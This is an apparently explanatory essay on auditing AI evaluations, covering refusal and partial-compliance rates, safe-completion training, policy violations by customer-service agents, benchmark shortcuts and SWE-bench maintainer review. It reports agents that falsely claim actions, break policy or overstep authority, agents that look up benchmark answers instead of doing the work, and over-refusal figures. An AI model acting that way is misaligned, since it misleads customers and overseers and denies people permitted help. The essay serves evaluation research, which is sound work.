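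Some filters reroute requests instead of refusing them. When Claude Fable 5's biology filter blocks a request, the system sends it to a less capable model, Opus 5. If Opus 5 answers, an auditor who checks only for refusals will record that Fable 5 did the task. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a new filter had cut these transfers by about 85%, but the filter still rerouted some topics, including molecular design, which covers the kind of work in RefusalBench. An audit of such a system has to record which model produced each answer.

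### Answers between refusal and compliance

The judges in RefusalBench used a scale with five labels: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. A partially compliant answer addresses the task but leaves out something substantial and adds caveats. The strict refusal rate counts it as no refusal, the same as a complete answer. The scale shows large differences between models on the dual-use requests:

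| Model | Full compliance | Partial compliance | Indirect refusal | Direct refusal | No usable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 64.3% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.8% | 21.3% | 14.9% | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59.1% | 36.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.2% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused requests at almost the same rate, but R1 gave a partial answer more than a third of the time. Weidener and colleagues call R1's pattern "hedge-but-help" and define it as refusing fewer than half of the dual-use requests and partially answering at least 10%. Nine of the 18 frontier models fit this definition. Raising the cutoff for partial answers to 15% would leave seven, because GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each partially answered 11.5%.

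Weidener and colleagues ranked the models with and without counting partial answers as refusals, and report a correlation of 0.997 between the two rankings over all requests. On the dual-use requests alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.9, and DeepSeek R1 moves from last place to eleventh. The treatment of partial answers therefore affects the ranking most on the requests where an auditor would care about it.

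It isn't clear how many of these answers are dangerous. Only 32.4% of the 540 partial answers from the nine models had a safety-related reason label, so many of the caveats may have been about something else, such as missing information. Weidener and colleagues note that a partial answer can be either a full procedure with a disclaimer or a redirection to harmless information, and they leave the question of which is more common to a later study.

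Röttger and colleagues had already labeled partial refusals separately in 2023. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%, often by objecting to the wording and then answering anyway. Its over-refusal rate was 38% without the partial refusals and 59.6% with them. When Röttger and colleagues used text matching or GPT-4 to label the answers, the rates changed and most of the partial refusals disappeared, but the five model setups they tested stayed in the same order on the safe questions.

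### Safe completion

In 2025 OpenAI began training models to give some of these intermediate answers on purpose. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that training a model either to comply or to refuse makes it depend too much on how a request sounds. OpenAI's o3 answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material in full, but refused when the same question was worded more suspiciously. Under safe completion, the model instead gives as much help as the safety policy allows, which may be a full answer, a general one without operational details, or a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. During training, each response receives the reward

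reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0 earns nothing. A bare refusal with a safety of 1 and a helpfulness of 0.1 earns 0.1, while an equally safe general explanation with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6. These scores are invented, but they show why the model learns to do more than refuse.

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare o3, which was trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained on safe completion. A language model graded the answers. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful. On a separate set of 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.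 GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the difference in moderate- or high-harm answers per prompt was even larger.

GPT-5 Thinking is a newer and more capable model, so these gains can't all come from safe completion. To isolate its effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in safety training method. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others. On the biology prompts, it was as safe as the refusal-trained version and about half a point more helpful on a scale from 1 to 4. People who compared the two versions' answers to prompts about illicit behavior rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained ones. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%.

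The largest gain in the controlled test, more than one point of helpfulness on malicious prompts, comes partly from the scoring scale. A bare refusal gets 1, general safety advice gets 2, and concrete alternatives get 3, so a model can gain two points without answering any more of the request. The advice or alternatives may still help someone who worded an innocent question badly, but they don't provide what the person asked for.

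Benchmarks that count refusals differ in how they treat safe completions. XSTest counts an answer that offers only alternatives as a full refusal. BioTIER counts an answer as a refusal if it gives general information in place of what the user asked for, but not if it gives part of the requested content. RefusalBench could count a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details as partial compliance, and so as a failure to refuse. If a developer replaced refusals of dual-use requests with such answers, its model's J would then fall, even if the answers gave away nothing dangerous. Grading the content separately for safety and helpfulness, as Yuan and colleagues do, avoids this problem, though someone must still decide which details are dangerous.

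## Customer-service agents that complete the task but break the rules

Refusal rates measure only whether a model takes on a request. For agents that do, auditors usually report the task success rate, the share of runs whose final outcome passes the benchmark's check. An agent can pass that check even if it broke its employer's rules or misinformed the customer along the way.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used simulation of customer service, with 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each run, a language model plays a customer with a request, such as returning a water bottle. The agent talks to the customer, uses software tools to look up and change records, and has a policy document to follow. The tools enforce some of the policy, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent has to apply other rules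 itself, such as baggage allowances.

At the end of a run, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. It also checks whether the agent's messages contain any required information, such as a refund amount. The run scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. This makes scoring fast and lets the conversation take any course. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still score 1.

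### Six more conditions for success

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use the term "corrupt success" for a run that completes the task but breaks the rules. They had GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 attempt every task four times, then used GPT-5 to check each transcript for six kinds of failure.

In an invented example, Dana wants to return a kettle and get her money back on the card she paid with. She asks how long the refund will take and says she doesn't want to be transferred to a colleague. The order record shows a price of $54, and the policy requires the agent to get her explicit confirmation first. At the end, the database shows the kettle as returned and $54 refunded to the right card, so the benchmark counts a success. The agent could still have failed any of the six checks:

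| Check | What it requires | How the agent could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Actions follow the policy | It submits the return before Dana confirms |
| Policy faithfulness | Statements about the policy are true | It invents a rule that used kettles are not returnable |
| Execution consistency | Claims about its own actions are true | It says it has emailed a receipt but never did |
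| Data faithfulness | Figures and facts match the records | It tells Dana she will get $45 |
| Intent adherence | The customer's stated wishes are respected | It tries to transfer her to a colleague |
| Question fulfillment | The customer's questions get an answer | It never says how long the refund will take |

Cao and colleagues then multiply the benchmark's score by the results of the six checks:

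gated success = task success × policy compliance × policy faithfulness × execution consistency × data faithfulness × intent adherence × question fulfillment.

Every factor is 1 or 0, so a single failure makes the product 0. If the agent's only mistake was to quote $45, the run scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0. Exact-match scoring of long answers is strict in the same way. An agent that passes each check in 95% of runs, independently of the others, passes all six in only 74%.

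The table shows the success rates before and after gating. The corrupt share is the fraction of original successes that failed at least one check.

| Model | Retail, original | Retail, gated | Corrupt share | Airline, original | Airline, gated | Corrupt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
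| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

Gating lowered every model's average score in both domains, by between 16 and 52 points. The share of retail tasks that GPT-5 completed in all four runs fell further than its average, from 58% to 24%. GPT-5 still ranked first in both domains, but Mistral and Kimi swapped second and third place in retail, where Mistral led by 0.68 to 0.61 before gating and trailed by 0.16 to 0.27 afterwards. In the airline domain, Kimi stayed ahead of Mistral.

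Mistral's original 7-point lead in retail was less certain than Kimi's 11-point lead after gating. If the four runs of each task always ended the same way, Mistral's lead would be only about one standard error and Kimi's about two.

### Missed violations and false alarms

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had labeled corrupt successes and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. In a separate random sample of 150 of the judge's findings, they confirmed 89.3%. Some false alarms came from wording, such as when the judge treated "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different. Restoring the seven airline runs that the judge wrongly disqualified would raise each model's gated rate by at most 1.5 points, without changing their ranking.

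These checks cover only the violations that the judge reported, not those it missed. This matters because GPT-5, like the judge in Zhang's experiment, was also grading itself. It would have had to miss many of its own violations to change the winner. Kimi would catch up in retail only if more than half of GPT-5's gated successes, and none of Kimi's, contained a missed violation. In the airline tasks, about a third of GPT-5's would be enough. GPT-5 also came first on the benchmark's original score, which didn't involve the judge.

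Some of the confirmed violations were not really the agent's fault. In one run, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, which was against policy. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered her a new flight. She accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 had no chance to book it, and the judge recorded a broken promise. If GPT-5 had booked the flight, the run would have scored 0, because the answer key allowed no change to the database. The run would have failed the gate anyway, because GPT-5 had earlier tried to transfer the customer after she had ruled that out.

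### What counts as a violation

The gate gives every violation the same weight. Mistral charged $209 to a customer who had agreed to $69, and Kimi told another that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. In a third case, Kimi said basic-economy tickets can't be changed, without mentioning that the customer could upgrade to another cabin. All three runs score 0. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by the risk they create, but have not yet done so.

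The corrupt share is much lower if a success counts as corrupt only when the agent's conduct broke the policy. In Cao and colleagues' breakdown of the airline cases, this happened in 11% of GPT-5's successes, 15% of Kimi's and 29% of Mistral's. The other corrupt successes involved only false statements, unanswered questions and similar failures. The three models stay in the same order, so here the choice of definition affects the level more than the ranking.

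Software that checks only tool calls against written rules may find fewer violations still. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports that in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 10 of one model's 189 successful airline runs broke a rule that the paper's software could check, as did 17 of another model's 98. The paper's explanation is that a forbidden change to the database usually leaves it in the wrong state, so the run fails anyway. The benchmark's score therefore catches forbidden changes better than it catches false statements or skipped steps, which leave no trace in the database.

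*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) checked far more rules. Its program, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions, including more than 100 for the airline, and then to judge each transcript against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on 58 runs of τ²-bench, and 48 of these (83%) contained at least one violation. The most common violation was sending the customer a message and calling a tool at the same time, which AgentPex found 449 times in Claude's 140 transcripts.

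The agent's instructions explicitly forbid this, but it rarely affects the customer. OpenAI's o4-mini never did it, but in seven instances it changed a customer's account without verifying the customer's identity, which neither Claude nor GPT-4.1 did. A simple count of violations would make Claude look far worse, although a company would probably worry more about the missing identity checks. Sharma and colleagues also warn that their overall score can penalize one mistake twice, because the model sometimes extracts the same rule under two headings.

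### Tasks that reward breaking the policy

Gating can only remove successes, so it can't correct cases where the benchmark wrongly failed an agent. Such cases were a serious problem in the airline tasks, 25 of which Kirgis and colleagues removed as faulty. *SABER*, by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon, had already audited the same tasks. By Kirgis and colleagues' count, the Amazon team flagged 24 of the 50 tasks, including 20 of the 25 that they removed themselves. The two teams agree on 41 tasks (Cohen's kappa 0.64), so even careful readers don't fully agree on which tasks are faulty. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page now carries a warning about known problems in 24 tasks and a link to a version without them.

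In one faulty task, a customer complains about a delayed flight. The policy allows compensation only if the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wanted to do neither, but the answer key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate. Kirgis and colleagues found nine tasks in which the answer key conflicts with the policy. An agent can pass such a task only by breaking the policy, so every success is corrupt. If Cao and colleagues used any such tasks, those tasks would have raised the corrupt share.

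Correcting the tasks can also change the ranking. On the original airline tasks, Cuadron and colleagues found GPT-5 last at 45.3%, behind Qwen3-Thinking (49.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (51.3%). On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 came first at 78.9%, ahead of Claude (72.1%) and Qwen (58.5%). With only 50 tasks, neither the original differences nor GPT-5's final lead over Claude is large enough to be reliable. But GPT-5 gained 34 points and Qwen only 9, so the faults lowered some models' scores more than others. Better answer keys account for only part of the gain, because Cuadron and colleagues also rewrote vague instructions to the simulated customer and ran the agents again. Sierra, the company that developed the benchmark, included corrections from Amazon and others in a later version, *τ³-Bench*.

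A benchmark designer who counts a run as a success only if it follows the rules also needs to know that agents can complete the tasks without breaking one. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests this on a benchmark of 648 tasks. A run is a clean success only if the agent finishes without overstepping its authority. Eight models attempted each task up to four times. On 86% of the tasks, at least one run was a clean success. On another 5%, agents finished the task but overstepped every time. Those tasks may have no permitted solution, or the models may have failed to find one.

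### Scores that shortcuts raise and faulty setups lower

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark score can't support a decision to deploy an agent unless someone also does log analysis, the systematic study of the agent's transcripts. People infer from the score that the agent has an ability, that the ability will be useful in practice, and that the agent will use it safely. Each of these inferences can be wrong without the score changing.

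In 13 of the airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, the simulated customer presses the agent for an exception to the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar rates of succeeding in all five runs of a task, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in to the customer. This difference would soon be apparent to a company whose customers argue more than the simulated ones.

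Transcripts also show that agents sometimes succeed without doing the intended work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) collected 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Some agents that were supposed to answer questions by researching the web found the benchmark's dataset online and looked up the answers. The transcripts also revealed a data leak in a scaffold (the prompts, tools and control software around a model) for τ-bench. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for the runs with this scaffold, but had to leave them out of their results.

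Kirgis and colleagues list similar cases from other evaluators. Agents in cybersecurity contests found published solutions, and agents asked to fix software bugs found later versions of the code in the project's history. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed a shortcut in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. In one task, GPT-5.4 was told to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the resulting plot, but it read the labels in the plotting code without running the programs.

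Other faults make agents look less capable than they are. On one cybersecurity benchmark, researchers raised an agent's performance by 10% just by installing software packages that the scaffold lacked. Overly strict limits on numerical answers led evaluators to underestimate Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on CORE-Bench by 17%. Kapoor and colleagues found that a web research benchmark's instruction not to guess lowered the scores of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which withheld correct answers when it was unsure of them. Since faults can raise or lower a success rate, an auditor can't treat an unexamined rate as an upper or lower limit on what an agent can do.

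Kirgis and colleagues answer two objections to their view. The first is that better benchmarks would make log analysis unnecessary. They reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as agents become more capable. The second is that only the outcome matters, so an agent that finds a shortcut has shown skill. They reply that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, and an agent that copied the answer may fail when there is none to copy. The second objection has some force when the same shortcut will be available in actual use, since a programmer who finds an existing fix has still solved the problem. But an auditor has to read the transcripts to know that the agent took a shortcut.

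### The cost and accuracy of log analysis

Reading transcripts with a language model can be cheap. AgentPex processes a transcript with about nine model calls in just over two minutes, for roughly two cents. But customer-service conversations are short, and Mohl and colleagues note that some evaluations use between 100 million and a billion tokens per task. Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis is still good value, because reading a few transcripts closely reveals more than additional runs would.

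The automated readers are not yet reliable enough to work alone. Mohl and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for four kinds of flaw: access to the answers, broken tools, unclear answer formats, and tasks that an agent could pass by guessing. They compared the results with human labels. GPT-5.4 did best on guessing, with a true-positive rate of 93% and a false-positive rate of 14%. Claude did worst on broken tools, with a true-positive rate of 17% and a false-positive rate of 8%. In CORE-Bench, for example, the automated readers treated missing software packages as a fault, although installing them is part of the task. The human reviewers could see the automated results while labeling, which may have inflated the measured agreement.

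Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result when they asked GPT-5 to find the faulty airline tasks. It flagged 23 of the 25 they had identified by hand, but also 12 sound ones. The flags are useful for deciding what a person should read first, but an auditor who removed every flagged task without reading it would have discarded nearly half of the sound ones.

Mohl and colleagues calculate that a person who catches 80% of cases can rule out a flaw in 5% or more of transcripts by reading about 75 and finding none. An automated reader that catches half of cases would have to read about 120. Measuring how many cases an automated reader misses requires about 100 confirmed cases. If one transcript in ten contains the flaw, people have to read around 1,000 transcripts to find that many.

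Some faults never appear in a transcript, such as an error in the program that scores the final answer. Outside auditors often can't see the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues expect developers to object to publishing transcripts because of privacy, trade secrets, and the risk that future models might learn the answers from them. The researchers propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

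## Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

Benchmarks for coding agents have the same weakness as the customer-service benchmark, where agents could pass the final check after breaking the rules. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, consists of 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch succeeds if it passes tests that the agent never sees, which check that the problem is gone and that the rest of the program still works. In a real project, a maintainer would also read the patch before merging it, and might reject it for being hard to read or ignoring the project's conventions.

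In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how much this matters. Four active maintainers of three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025. For each patch, the maintainers said whether they would merge it or request changes, and why.

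METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch, and it mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. Maintainers saw the same problem several times with different solutions, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient. The blinding was imperfect because maintainers may have recognized a model's style or remembered a human patch from their own project.

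### Adjusting for maintainers who reject good patches

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written patches, although their projects had merged all of them. METR attributes the other 32% to noise in the reviews and divides every merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. This adjustment is the Rogan-Gladen correction with a true-positive rate of 0.68 and a false-positive rate of 0. If maintainers also accept some bad patches, the adjusted rates are too high.

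After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With only 47 human patches, that figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, and across that range the gap would run from about 16 to 30 points. METR also tried a more lenient criterion, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The adjusted scores were again roughly half the test scores, so the conclusion about the level doesn't depend on maintainers rejecting patches over minor details.

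The main analysis also assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. METR checked 31 failing patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where a valid patch had failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives more reason to doubt this assumption. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. These problems, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the whole benchmark.

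These faults could account for part of METR's gap but probably not all of it. Suppose the three projects had the average share of faulty problems, every patch for those problems failed unfairly, and maintainers would have merged these patches as often as the ones that passed (about 40% of the time). The average adjusted merge rate would then rise by about 10 points, leaving a gap of about 15 points.

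### Why maintainers rejected working code

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that passed the tests: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to solve the problem. Only the last two are failures the tests were supposed to detect. Code quality affects a different estimand, the share of patches a project would accept.

The reasons patches were unsuccessful also show progress that a single pass rate doesn't show. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that both passed the tests and satisfied the maintainers barely rose. But many of Claude Opus 4's unsuccessful patches had only quality problems, while more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

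METR had found a larger gap in a 2025 pilot, *Research Update*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 problems from two other open-source projects and passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff read 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and judged none of them ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, while the original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to solve each of the 18 problems from scratch. The pilot is less reliable than the later study because it was small and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. It was also stricter in one respect, because reviewers faulted all four passing patches for lacking adequate tests of their own, a flaw that maintainers in the 2026 study were told to ignore.

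### From success rates to time horizons

METR is best known for summarizing an agent's ability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the agent itself can work.

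To estimate it, METR records how long each task takes people and fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × (ln *h* − ln *t*).

When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero and *p* is 50%. The slope *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance of success, the odds are 4 to 1, so the left side is ln 4. Solving for *t* gives

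80% horizon = 50% horizon × exp(−ln 4 / *b*).

With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.5, it is only a sixteenth. Two models with different slopes can therefore change places:

| Model | 50% horizon | Slope *b* | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 120 minutes | 0.6 | 12 minutes |
| F | 90 minutes | 1.0 | 22.5 minutes |

Model E is more likely to succeed on tasks longer than about an hour, and model F on shorter ones. F is the better choice for someone who needs an agent to be reliable on short jobs, despite its shorter 50% horizon.

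The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports a change of this kind in METR's 2025 figures. Grok 4 had a longer 50% horizon than OpenAI's o3, at 1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes. But o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the record for the 80% horizon, at 20 minutes, until GPT-5 reached 25 minutes.

This reversal may be noise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Fitting curves with the same slope for all models predicted held-out results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. If the slope is the same for all models, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two always rank models in the same order.

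Nguyen and Fithian also question whether equal ratios of horizons represent equal improvements. They let difficulty vary more flexibly with human time and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

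### Horizons under tests and under review

In an appendix to the 2026 study, METR calculated time horizons from the SWE-bench patches, once with the test results and once with the maintainers' decisions:

| Model | 50% horizon, tests | 50% horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
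| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

METR calculates that the tests overstate Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon about sevenfold. GPT-5 also falls from second place to a tie for last, and Kendall's tau between the rankings in the columns is only 0.3.

Such a large ratio can come from a moderate difference in success rates. Suppose a model's success rate on tasks of a certain length is 60% under the tests and 35% under review. The log-odds fall by about 1.02, and the formula divides this by the slope to get the change in ln *h*. With a slope of 1, the horizon shrinks by a factor of about 2.8. With a slope of 0.5, it shrinks by a factor of nearly eight. A sevenfold difference in horizon and a 24-point difference in success rate can therefore describe much the same disagreement, though the first sounds far more dramatic.

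METR calls these horizons less stable than its usual ones because the SWE-bench problems cover a narrow range of human times. Few problems are short or long enough to show where the curve crosses 50%, so METR had to extrapolate. The human times are also rough, because SWE-bench gives only ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR used the geometric mean of each (30 minutes in this case). METR describes no adjustment for the 68% baseline in this part of the analysis. If it made none, some of the sevenfold difference comes from maintainers' tendency to reject good patches. The ranking of models with maintainer horizons of two to eight minutes is especially doubtful, since small changes in the fit could reorder them.

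### Evidence that maintainer-judged progress is slower

METR also estimated that, from older to newer models, the adjusted merge rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). The difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

The result depends heavily on which data METR included. When METR kept only the four models that were state of the art at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The merge rate rose more slowly than the test score on Sphinx and pytest, but nominally faster on scikit-learn. For time horizons, the 95% interval for the difference in doubling time ran from −158 months to 2 months, a range METR considers too wide to take seriously. METR therefore calls its evidence for slower progress weak.

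The comparison also depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or relative to the average. METR's raw and adjusted results imply that the test score rose by about 28 points a year and the raw merge rate by about 12 or 13. Their averages were 58% and 23%, so each rose by roughly half its average per year. Someone who wants to know when agents will reach a fixed level, such as 80% of patches merged, needs the gain in points. Showing that maintainers' standards are holding back progress would take more evidence than these five models provide.

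### One attempt, noisy reviews and repeatable tests

METR points out that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Its merge rate estimates how often a project could accept an agent's first attempt unchanged. The time needed to finish the work would be more informative for a team that sends patches back for revision, but the 26 minutes in the pilot is only a rough guess at it.

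Another objection is that maintainers disagree, and because each patch had a single reviewer, the study cannot show how often two maintainers of the same project would agree. But random disagreement would also affect the human-written patches, and maintainers accepted 68% of those, compared with about 40% of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. METR cautions against treating this as a fair comparison between people and models, because the human patches had already been through a real review.

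Anyone can rerun tests on a new model quickly and cheaply and get comparable results. Having maintainers review patches is expensive, and their standards may change as agents write more of the code. An auditor could combine the two methods with prediction-powered inference, running the tests on every patch and asking maintainers to review a random sample of each model's patches.

The study includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but newer models have not clearly closed the gap between performance on benchmarks and performance on work that people judge. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks taken from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

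### METR's current horizons

Time horizons have grown so much since 2025 that METR's older tasks can no longer measure them well. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

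METR has since published an evaluation that includes longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new evaluation also includes work that people have to judge. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

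A model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on the tasks and on the human completion times. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the calculation treats human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong, for example if METR's testers on the hardest tasks were also the most skilled. ErnestScribbler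 did not have the data to check this.

METR also warns against applying its horizons to ordinary jobs. Its older tasks are mostly well-specified software problems that a program can score, and the human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than its regular developers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios reflect both the difference between benchmarks and real work and any error in the extrapolation, so they don't measure how much METR's own results overstate ability.

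### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 for two reasons. The first was that its audit of 138 problems found faulty tests. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

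The second reason was contamination, meaning that the problems or their solutions had appeared in the models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each reproduced parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter that the tests required but the description left out.

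The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If the 82 faulty problems are practically impossible to solve without inside knowledge, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84%. Further gains would then be hard to distinguish from better memory of the benchmark. OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro and recommended using it instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

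The tests overstated the success of the models in METR's study but may come to understate the success of newer models, because a growing share of the problems that models still fail are faulty.

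## Success once, on average and every time over repeated runs

The coding agents in METR's study attempted each problem once, so the results can't show how many of their successes they would have repeated. Suppose an auditor runs two models four times on each of ten tasks. Model G succeeds half the time on every task, while Model H always succeeds on four tasks and never on the other six.

| Summary statistic | Model G | Model H |
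|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Any-of-4 success | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| All-of-4 success | 0.06 | 0.40 |

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, independently each time, it succeeds in all *K* runs with probability *p*^*K*. For G, the all-of-4 rate is 0.5^4, or about 0.06. The any-of-4 rate follows from the formula for repeated jailbreak attempts. H scores 0.40 on every line because repeating a task never changes its result. G beats H on a single run but falls behind when two runs must both succeed, because its all-of-2 rate is 0.25.

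The average doesn't show how success is spread over the tasks. A third model that always succeeded on five tasks and never on the other five would have the same average as G, but its any-of-4 and all-of-4 rates would both be 0.50. A model with an average of 0.50 can therefore have an all-of-4 rate anywhere from 0.06 to 0.50.

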